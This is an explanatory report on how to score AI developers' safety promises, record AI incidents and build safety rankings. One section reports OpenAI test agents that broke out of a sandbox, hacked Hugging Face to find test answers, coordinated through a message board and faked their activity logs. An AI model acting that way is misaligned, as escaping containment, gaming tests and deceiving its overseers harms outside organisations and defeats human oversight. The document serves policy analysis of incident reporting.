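Promises are harder to score than disclosures, because someone has to decide what would count as keeping them. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments:

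- test models for dangers, using their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can do, their limits and their proper uses
- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
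- support work on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. The promise to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators: cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count, so each company controlled the evidence for its own score.

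The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Apple had also signed at least ten months after everyone else. Protecting model weights had the worst results, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it and none met all three indicators. (One passage in the study puts the average at 22.9%, but only 17% fits the companies' individual scores.)

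High scores need checking too. Watermarking had the best average, at 92.2%, partly because the researchers gave the points to the half of the companies that make no models that produce audio or images, and so had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any commitment. A database should mark watermarking "not applicable" for the others so that nobody counts it as a promise kept.

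### Does a zero mean inaction or silence?

A company that scored zero on protecting its weights may still have protected them. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no sufficient public evidence, whatever the reason. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept its promise to protect its weights without disclosing how it did so.

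A company that disclosed nothing about how it secures its model weights might have had a good reason, since a detailed account could help thieves. That can't justify complete silence, though. At least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

Later evidence suggests that some companies scored zero because they hadn't disclosed their protections, not because they had none. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their flagship model's weights, and Wan and colleagues report that the index prompted some of these disclosures. IBM, which had scored zero in the White House study, described its access controls when asked. The comparison is rough, because only six companies appear in both studies and the index also counts a statement that no measures exist as disclosure. Some companies may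 also have improved their security between the two studies. The scores don't show how many of the eleven had been protecting their weights all along.

Human researchers can also miss information. Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that hadn't written reports. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed, while for 8 it missed information that the team had found. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so people still had to check its findings.

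A database can keep these cases apart by replacing the zero with a status.

| Status | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence found | Public documents show the practice | Anthropic's security standard mentions a programme on insider risk |
| Developer says no | It states that it doesn't do this | IBM did not measure how far Granite 3's training data overlapped with its tests |
| Declined | It refuses to answer, with or without a reason | Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators |
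| Developer doesn't know | Another company holds the information | A developer that rents computing power may have no figures for energy use |
| None found | Someone searched and found nothing | Eleven companies on protecting weights |
| Not applicable | The promise or question doesn't fit the company | Watermarking, for a company whose models only produce text |

If a developer gives a reason for declining to disclose something, the database should record that reason alongside the zero, so that readers can assess it. Google, for example, told the researchers that publishing the computing power used in training could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Readers can weigh this against IBM and Writer's decision to publish the same figure. But the developers of the most expensive models tend to disclose least about computing power, and they may have more to lose by disclosing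 it.

An entry of "None found" needs a date and a list of the places searched. Whoever records it should also ask the developer, because readers learn slightly more about a company that ignores a direct question than about one that nobody asked.

### Logging a promise that changes

A company can change a promise by replacing a web page, and the old wording may then be hard to find. Wang and colleagues found that companies often retire documents or bury them several layers deep on their websites. People compiling a database should therefore save a copy of each promise on the day it appears, and log every later change with the old and new wording, the date and the stated reason.

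Amazon's answers to the transparency index in 2024 and 2025, which Wan and colleagues print side by side, make a small but complete example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promise | Amazon, on telling customers when it updates a model |
| Old wording | "We will notify customers when we release a new version", with time to migrate |
| New wording | Amazon "does not publicly disclose versioning protocols" for its Nova models, but its Bedrock service gives each model a lifecycle stage |
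| Date | Between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index |
| Stated reason | None in the published answer |
| Scope | The old wording covers Amazon's Titan models, the new wording its Nova models |

The line on scope keeps the entry fair, because the log shows only that Amazon no longer makes the promise publicly for its newer models. Amazon may still be keeping the promise to Titan customers, and Nova customers may get the same notice in practice, so it would be wrong to record the promise as broken.

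The most important changes are to companies' pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous levels of ability. Anthropic changed its pledge in version 3.0 of its safety framework, in February 2026. The institute reports that some of the four companies cite conditions that depend on what competitors do.

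There is a serious argument for such conditions. A developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals, and if they build the same dangerous system a few months later, the pause will have protected nobody. It may even do harm if the developer that stopped was doing the most safety research. People who accept this argument see the old pledges as a mistake and would rather a company corrected it openly than left a promise in place that it no longer intended to follow.

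Critics reply that a pledge to stop matters most when it is hard to keep, and that the companies knew about the competition when they made their pledges. The institute's reviewers wrote of a "moving goalpost" and argued that the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Splitting the pledges into their terms shows how much these statements differ from the earlier pledges as the Future of Life Institute describes them.

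| Term | Earlier pledges | Statements in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would stop | The developer, on its own | Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the US and China |
| What others must do first | Nothing | Agree to stop at the same time, on identical terms that outsiders can verify |
| What would trigger it | The developer's models approach a danger threshold | Not defined |

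The 2026 statements also leave open what would end a pause and who would decide. A company could sincerely support a joint pause and never have to act on it, because the conditions depend on its competitors and on whether at least two governments are willing to let their companies agree.

A database should have a separate entry for each of the four companies, with sentences copied from the old and new versions of its policy. "Weakened" is the institute's judgement, so it belongs in a separate field, along with any other criticism. The entry should also quote in full any explanation the company gave.

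The log should also record when a developer changed a pledge and what its latest tests had found at the time. A developer that rewrites a pledge years before it could apply may simply have changed its mind, but if its models are approaching the threshold that triggers the pledge, readers will reasonably suspect that the pledge had become inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute notes that in the first half of 2026, models reached abilities that their own developers considered too consequential to release without strong restrictions.

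### Why counting broken promises can reward vague ones

Suppose one developer promises to publish its safety tests within 30 days of every release, and another promises to share safety information "where appropriate". The first publishes one set of tests 10 days late, and the second publishes nothing all year. A scorecard that counts broken promises would record one for the first developer and none for the second, so both would learn to make vaguer promises.

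Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Google was significantly late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers took this up because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents, which gave them grounds to accuse it of being late.

A scorecard that only counted retreats from pause pledges would have the same problem. It would rank Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai above Anthropic, because those four have published no safety framework and so had no framework pledge to weaken. The Future of Life Institute avoided this by also grading what the frameworks contain, and all four got lower overall grades than any of the companies that retreated.

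Vague promises are also easier to keep, because scorers tend to accept modest evidence. One of the White House commitments was to protect children, with no explanation of what that required. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child protection organisations, although they note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other actions worked against the commitment. The rule was consistent, and a stricter one would have been hard to defend when the promise was so unclear. But a company can be credited with keeping a promise to protect children even if nobody has established that children are safer.

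Vagueness doesn't always help a company, because a lot depends on how strictly the scorers read a vague promise. The commitments also mention "empowering trust and safety teams", but only Google and Inflection got that point, because the researchers looked for evidence that such a team had enough resources or real authority. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. The two scorers in the White House study initially agreed on only 75.6% of their decisions, well below the figure for the transparency index, and the researchers blame this partly on ambiguous wording.

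Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They also want commitments to fit each company's business, since a promise to guard model weights means little from a company that hardly develops models. They suggest that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they have done about each commitment.

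Before checking whether a company kept a promise, compilers can record how precise the promise is. It is precise enough to check if it states who will do what, by when, and what evidence would settle the matter. The database can then show the number of checkable promises next to the number broken. For example, one developer might make ten promises, nine of them checkable, and keep seven of those nine and break two. Another might make ten promises, only one of them checkable, and keep that one. A count of broken promises alone would favour the second developer, even though the first demonstrably kept seven promises and the second only one.

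A developer could still inflate its total by making precise promises about trivial things, such as the format of its system cards. The database should therefore group promises by subject and show their full text. Readers could then see whether a developer has made any checkable promise about the most important decisions, such as when it would delay a release.

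## Recording incidents, and what workplace safety figures teach

A developer can keep every checkable promise and still release a model that harms someone. Incident records are supposed to catch this, because they cover what a system did, regardless of what its developer promised. But an incident only enters a public record if somebody notices it and discloses it, either by choice or because they have to. This happens much more often with some developers than with others.

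### How incidents become public

Most entries in incident databases start as news stories. Rodrigues and colleagues found that one database, the AIAAIC Repository, requires coverage by trusted mainstream outlets such as Reuters. This excludes rumours, but also any incident that no journalist has heard of. The number of articles is also a poor measure of the number of events. In November 2023 the AI Incident Database held 2,872 reports about 583 incidents and 215 "issues", its term for alleged harms that have yet to occur or come to light.

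Government officials typically learn of AI failures from the media, according to Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database in the US (Bloomberg Government, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025).

Some incidents become public because a company discloses them. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were in a sandbox, a sealed environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software. They found a previously unknown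 flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might store the answers to the test.

Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Meta has also disclosed incidents of unauthorised access, and Reuters linked OpenAI to a hijacked German website in May 2026, an incident the company had not made public.

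### What the new laws let the public see

California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists four kinds of incident in the New York law:

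- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law defines these risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage)
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

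Only the item on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 shows that legislators narrowed some of the law's categories to incidents that result in harm.

California's law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires only four pieces of information about each incident: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's form will require the same four, according to IRMI. Neither state requires information on who found the problem or when the developer fixed it.

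The public will see even less, because California's law exempts developers' reports from public records requests. Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, has a *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page that links to a portal where anyone can file a report confidentially. From January 2027 the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary, but the summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so a database that compares named developers can't use it. New York's reports will also be confidential, according to PolicyRisk. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois has since passed a law that also includes incident reporting.

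The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to report them to national authorities. The European Commission issued draft guidance on this duty in September 2025, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) reported. But A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 regulation that delays the obligations on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the delayed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so companies probably have little to report under Article 73 yet. Article 55 is more relevant to developers like OpenAI, because it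 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

| Duty | Status | Deadline | Who receives reports | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency services office | At most a yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
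| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the state's financial regulator | At most a yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Rules on high-risk systems delayed | 15 days at most, less for deaths | National authorities | No individual reports |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | No individual reports |

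The Hugging Face breach was the first big test of SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency services office said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The official's answer is open to question. The exclusion for tests, at least in New York's wording, covers those designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. In late August, after the official spoke, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception and that the exclusion does not cover it, because the test was not designed to elicit deception. Even then, the developer would have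 to report it only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI itself has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a review of the law's first year, also concludes that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

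### Why the safer developer can report more incidents

Suppose developer A has 20 incidents in a year and detects 90% of them, while developer B has 40 and detects 30%. If both report everything they detect, A reports 18 and B reports 12. B appears to have had a third fewer incidents than A, although it had twice as many.

This can also make an improving developer look worse. If A had 30 incidents the year before and detected half, it would have reported 15. Its real total would then have fallen by a third while its reported total rose by a fifth.

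The real number of incidents is the reported number divided by the detection rate. Outsiders don't know that rate, and the developer may not know it either, but they can estimate it if the record shows who found each incident. Suppose outside researchers, working independently, find ten of each developer's incidents. If A's staff had already found nine of A's ten, A probably detects about 90% of its incidents, and since it reported 18, the total is probably about 20. If B's staff had already found three of B's ten, B probably detects about 30%, and since it reported 12, the total is probably about 40.

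Ecologists use much the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking some animals and checking how many in the next catch have a mark. With only ten cases, the estimate is rough. It will also understate how many incidents were missed if outsiders and staff both find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones.

Even an accurate count of incidents needs a denominator, the amount of activity that produced them. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation far more because the government knows how safe flying is per mile. AI has no agreed equivalent of a mile. If one developer has 12 incidents in 600 million conversations and another has 3 in 30 million, the second has a quarter of the incidents but five times the rate. Conversations would be the wrong unit for an AI agent that works alone for a day, or for an incident during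 testing. A database should therefore record whatever measure of use is available and state the unit.

Press attention distorts counts further. The OECD's database showed almost 50% more incidents in October 2025 than in April. It draws on news reports, so the rise could reflect more failures, wider use of AI or more journalists covering it. Readers can't tell which from the count alone. Well-known developers also attract more coverage, so the same failure is more likely to be recorded at OpenAI than at a little-known company.

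### Fifty years of counting injuries

Workplace safety officials have dealt with these problems for much longer. US employers must record a work-related injury or illness if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid, or if it has certain other serious consequences, such as loss of consciousness. For about 50 years, companies have turned these records into a recordable injury rate:

Recordable injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

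The injury rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A company with 3 injuries in a million hours has a rate of 0.6.

That figure is much less precise than it looks, because chance has a large effect on small counts. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which shows how much a count varies when the underlying risk stays the same. For 3 injuries in a million hours, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.12 to 1.75, so the company could be very safe or fairly dangerous. A company whose underlying rate is 0.6 would record no injuries in about one year in twenty, and might mistake that for an improvement.

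In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) analysed 17 years of data on the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), covering, by their count, 3.26 trillion hours of work. They found that between 96% and 98% of the variation in the rate was random, and that the rate had no discernible association with deaths. They concluded that using it to compare companies, projects or teams is statistically invalid in nearly every practical circumstance.

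A company would need at least 300 million hours of work, or about 150,000 people working full time for a year, to justify reporting its injury rate to even one decimal place, according to ENR's *Civil Engineering Professor Challenges Conventional Wisdom on Measuring Jobsite Safety*. The rate can still be informative for a whole industry, where the hours run into billions. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) notes that nobody had explicitly intended the rate for comparisons.

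Serious AI incidents are much rarer than workplace injuries, so chance affects their counts even more. If two equally safe developers with the same amount of use had four serious incidents between them, the split would be 3–1 or 4–0 more than 60% of the time. Ranking them by number of incidents would therefore usually make one look safer than the other because of chance alone.

### Why injuries go unrecorded

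Under-recording always lowers an injury rate, whereas chance can move it either way. In *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process Could Improve the Accuracy of Worker Injury and Illness Data* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. Employers or workers had pressured more than a third of them to provide too little treatment, so that the injury wouldn't have to be recorded. For example, a cut treated with stitches must be recorded, but one covered with a plaster usually doesn't have to be. Exponent (2023) also lists under-reporting and this kind of "case management" among the rate's known faults.

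The same office found that workers sometimes don't report injuries because they fear losing their jobs, or losing rewards tied to a low injury rate. Employers may leave injuries unrecorded because a high rate can lose them contracts. If a whole crew loses its bonus when one member reports a sprained wrist, the others have a reason to discourage the report.

The evidence that safety bonuses discourage injury reporting is weaker than the argument that they do. In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that a quarter of US manufacturers ran safety incentive programmes. Several experts told the GAO that rewarding low injury rates may discourage reporting, but the two studies it found on this effect detected no relationship. That isn't much reassurance, because unreported injuries are hard to count, which makes the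 effect hard to study. An AI developer that wants to reward safety could avoid the risk by paying people for finding problems and fixing them quickly, and never for a low incident total.

### Texas City

An accurate injury rate can also measure the wrong danger. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. A gauge gave a false reading and a high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid erupted from a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them in or near temporary trailers close to the unit, and injured 180.

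The refinery's managers had taken the low personal injury rate as a sign that safety was improving. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded in its *Refinery Explosion and Fire* report (2007) that relying on this rate had given a false picture of how well the refinery controlled the risk of fires and explosions. Other warnings had included three deaths at the site in 2004.

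BP also commissioned an independent panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to look at all five of its US refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions), and that this had significantly hindered its view of the risk. The panel added that other companies also used injury rates this way.

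Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, which employers can reduce with handrails, gloves and training. Preventing explosions depends on other things, such as accurate gauges and working alarms, so a company can be good at preventing one kind of accident and bad at preventing the other. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard for counting events that come before a disaster. Refineries that follow it record leaks by size, and each time a process exceeds its safe limits or sets off a safety device.

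SB 53 has a similar weakness to BP's injury rate, since most of its categories require someone to have been hurt. The models that left OpenAI's sandbox injured nobody, but they got past several barriers meant to contain them. An AI equivalent of the refinery standard would count such events directly, including each time a model leaves its test environment or a monitor misses something it should have caught. It should count them separately from everyday failures, like a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund policy. Otherwise, the total could fall because chatbots made fewer refund mistakes, even if the developer had become no better at containing its models.

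### When many reports are a good sign

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in much the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

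The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to close that gap. Pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses, and the design gives them several reasons to do so:

- NASA runs the system, so reports don't go to the regulator that could punish the person.
- Analysts remove names and other identifying details before publishing a report.
- The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.
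- Accidents and crimes get no protection.

People have since filed more than two million reports. Each one is a chance to fix a problem before it kills anyone, so people don't take the total as proof that flying has become more dangerous. If an airline's staff suddenly stopped reporting near misses, its safety managers would have more reason to worry than if reports doubled. But a high number can also mean that more is going wrong. NASA warns users not to treat the numbers as incident rates, because the reports are voluntary.

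If reports of near misses rise while harmful incidents stay level or fall, people are probably looking harder for them. If both rise, conditions may be getting worse.

The Future Society's proposal for AI borrows from this. Companies would have to report the most serious events, such as deaths or disruption to critical infrastructure, and could choose to report near misses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, objected that broad requirements would be a burden and produce information of little use. He preferred to concentrate on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, and warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie answered that taking part would help a company in court, because the company would have a record of learning from incidents and acting on them.

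Anonymity will be harder in AI than in aviation. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, and anyone who follows the industry could guess which developer a detailed report describes. Protected reports also can't be used in a scorecard that names companies. A public database can still record whether a developer takes part in a protected scheme, and leave the contents of the reports to the engineers who can use them.

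### The penalty for candour

Developers that voluntarily disclose an incident may draw more attention from regulators than those that stay quiet. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's breaches. The investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information in October and was assessing the replies.

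If OpenAI and Anthropic had kept quiet, and nobody else had traced the attacks to them, they might have faced no questions. Other developers that find a similar breach will know this when they decide what to publish. Companies that never look for such incidents have even less to fear, since they have nothing to disclose.

The Commission has good reasons to investigate anyway. The breaches harmed outside organisations, and regulators would be failing at their job if they dropped a matter because of a blog post. Bloomberg's sources said the possible offence was a failure to assess risks during internal research, so the companies would not be in trouble for disclosing. (The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers these incidents at all.) Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of press coverage, adds that the AI Office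 had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

OpenAI's candour was also limited. Hugging Face had detected the attack, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI said anything, so part of the story was already public. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Outsiders therefore learned a lot about the agents' actions but little about the company's.

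The fairest solution is probably to require every developer to report incidents, and to treat those that report promptly more leniently. Aviation shows that a regulator can be lenient about honest mistakes and still punish crimes. If every developer must report, those that do no longer stand out, and failing to report carries its own risk. New York State Senate legislators justify their law by saying that prompt reports let the government monitor emerging dangers. That monitoring can't work if only the most open companies report.

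Database compilers can reduce the penalty too. They can avoid scoring developers on their total number of incidents, and can list the incidents a developer found and disclosed itself separately from those that victims, researchers or journalists exposed.

### What an incident entry should contain

A useful entry lets readers judge how the developer behaved as well as how bad the event was. The Hugging Face breach shows which fields that requires, and how much can stay unknown even about a famous incident.

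| Field | Hugging Face breach, 2026 |
|---|---|
| What happened | OpenAI models left a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| Harm | Unauthorised access to a production database; in July it was unclear whether the models had taken customer data |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, among others |
| Setting | Internal test of hacking ability, with safety filters switched off |
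| Barriers that failed | The sandbox, through an unknown flaw in the service that fetched software |
| Amount of activity | About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack; no figure found for similar tests without incident |
| First warning | OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May |
| Who found it | Hugging Face, before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test |
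| Who disclosed it, and when | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI days later |
| When it was fixed | Hugging Face shut the intruders out in July; no date found for OpenAI's own repairs |
| Reports to authorities | Below the SB 53 threshold, according to California; OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement |
| Outside investigation | METR and Redwood Research, August 2026, with limits on dates and subject |

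The entry needs separate dates for the incident's start, first warning, discovery, disclosure and fix, because "days to disclosure" depends on which date the count starts from. OpenAI took about two months to disclose, counting from the irregular activity in May, but only days counting from when it linked the attack to its own test. The laws also count from different points. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident, while New York's 72 hours can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred.

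Developers and victims should also be able to dispute an entry. None of the four databases that Rodrigues and colleagues studied set out a detailed process for this. At a minimum, an entry should show the developer's response next to the disputed fact, and any earlier wording should stay visible after an editor changes it. An unproven allegation should stay labelled as one until there is better evidence.

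## Turning records into scores and rankings

An incident entry like the one for the Hugging Face breach has a dozen fields, and a database may hold hundreds of entries on each developer. Few readers will go through them all, so compilers usually condense them into scores. To do this they have to choose a scale, weight the items, deal with missing information, find someone to judge, and decide whether to publish one total for each developer. Any of these choices can change which developer ranks highest, though some matter much more than others.

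### Choosing a scale

The transparency index uses the simplest scale, a yes-or-no point for each indicator. Points are easy to check, but how informative they are depends on how much a company must do to earn them. Wan and colleagues explain that in earlier editions a company could earn a point by describing its language model as capable of "text generation". The 2025 edition requires a list of the abilities the company specifically trained for. Changes like this are a good reason not to compare scores across editions.

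SaferAI gives partial credit, scoring each of its 65 criteria as a percentage. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% means the safety framework doesn't mention a principle, and 100% means exemplary measures. SaferAI took its criteria largely from industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores are partly to be expected in a young industry.

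Percentages like these are hard to interpret without a comparison, so Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 51%, while the median company scored 18%. Anthropic's 34% is two-thirds of what the industry has already shown to be possible. Copying the best practices would earn 75% on risk governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, where no company is doing well.

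Reviewers for the AI Safety Index give each company American school grades based on fixed standards, so in principle every company could get an A. The Future of Life Institute then converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages them.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
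| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) |

Letter grades are easy to understand, but they can make tiny changes look important. OpenAI lost 0.03 points and dropped from C+ to C, while Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much and kept its grade. The institute appears to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 counts as a C although it is much closer to the 2.3 of a C+. A database that includes these grades should include the numerical scores too.

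### Setting the weights

The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. Each reviewer decides what matters most and gives the company one grade for the whole domain. The domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Existential safety, with 4 indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, with 10. A company that improved from an F to a D in either would gain about 0.17 points overall.

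This discretion lets an expert ignore a trivial indicator, such as a signature on a pledge. But nobody can work out how much any one indicator contributed to a grade, so a company can't tell exactly what it lost marks for, and readers can't apply their own weights.

Readers can still reweight the six domains, though this would make almost no difference to the order of the leaders. In the Summer 2026 edition, OpenAI's letter grade is no higher than Anthropic's in any domain, and Google DeepMind's is no higher than OpenAI's. Weights matter more further down the table. xAI got better grades than Z.ai for risk assessment and safety frameworks but finished two places lower, mainly because it got an F for current harms and Z.ai got a C-. Someone who distrusts safety benchmarks, which make up much of that domain, might rank xAI above Z.ai.

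AI Lab Watch (2025) published its weights, which ranged from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. The weights, which are often the first thing critics of a ranking attack, hardly affected the result. If all seven categories had counted equally, the three would have scored 26%, 20% and 15%, and the only real change in the order would have been xAI drawing level with Meta, both at about 4%.

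### Missing information

Suppose a developer meets five of ten indicators and fails one, and there is no information on the other four. It scores 50% if the compilers count missing answers as zero, and 83% (five out of six) if they leave those answers out. Its true score could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

Counting missing answers as zero lowers a developer's score for not disclosing, while leaving them out lets a developer raise its score by hiding bad results. The transparency index and SaferAI both use zeros, which is reasonable because the index measures disclosure and SaferAI measures what a document contains. A scorecard that claims to measure conduct should publish the range of scores possible given the missing answers. If two developers' ranges overlap a lot, it shouldn't rank one above the other.

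The AI Safety Index leaves its reviewers to deal with missing information and uses a survey to fill some of the gaps. Five companies answered the survey in each of the last two editions, but not the same five. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta answered in 2026 but not in 2025, and rose from sixth to fourth. Some of this movement may reflect who answered the survey, which the ranking alone doesn't show. The survey can't explain all of it, because Meta also published a more detailed safety framework between the two editions.

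### Who judges

Seven experts graded the Summer 2026 edition, including machine learning professors, governance researchers and the founder of a youth campaign group. Each graded only the domains they knew about. The panel had eight members in 2025, and since then two have left and one has joined.

With so few graders, one person can move a score. If four people grade a domain and one of them gives a C where a predecessor gave a B, the domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04, which is more than OpenAI lost between the two editions. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which probably makes reviewers more willing to grade harshly, but readers can't tell whether a C reflects general agreement or a split between an A and an F.

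The transparency index asks simpler questions, and its two scorers agreed 89.4% of the time in 2025. That figure is slightly flattering. Before the companies replied, they had earned only about 31% of the available points, and two people handing out points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

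(0.894 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.75

SaferAI publishes a score for every company on every criterion, 780 in all, each with a supporting quotation and the reasoning behind it, so that outsiders can dispute any of them.

Judges can reach quite different conclusions about the same documents. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades safety frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI. SaferAI's scorers put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the Index's Winter 2025 panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. The two groups may have read different versions of the frameworks, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the difference.

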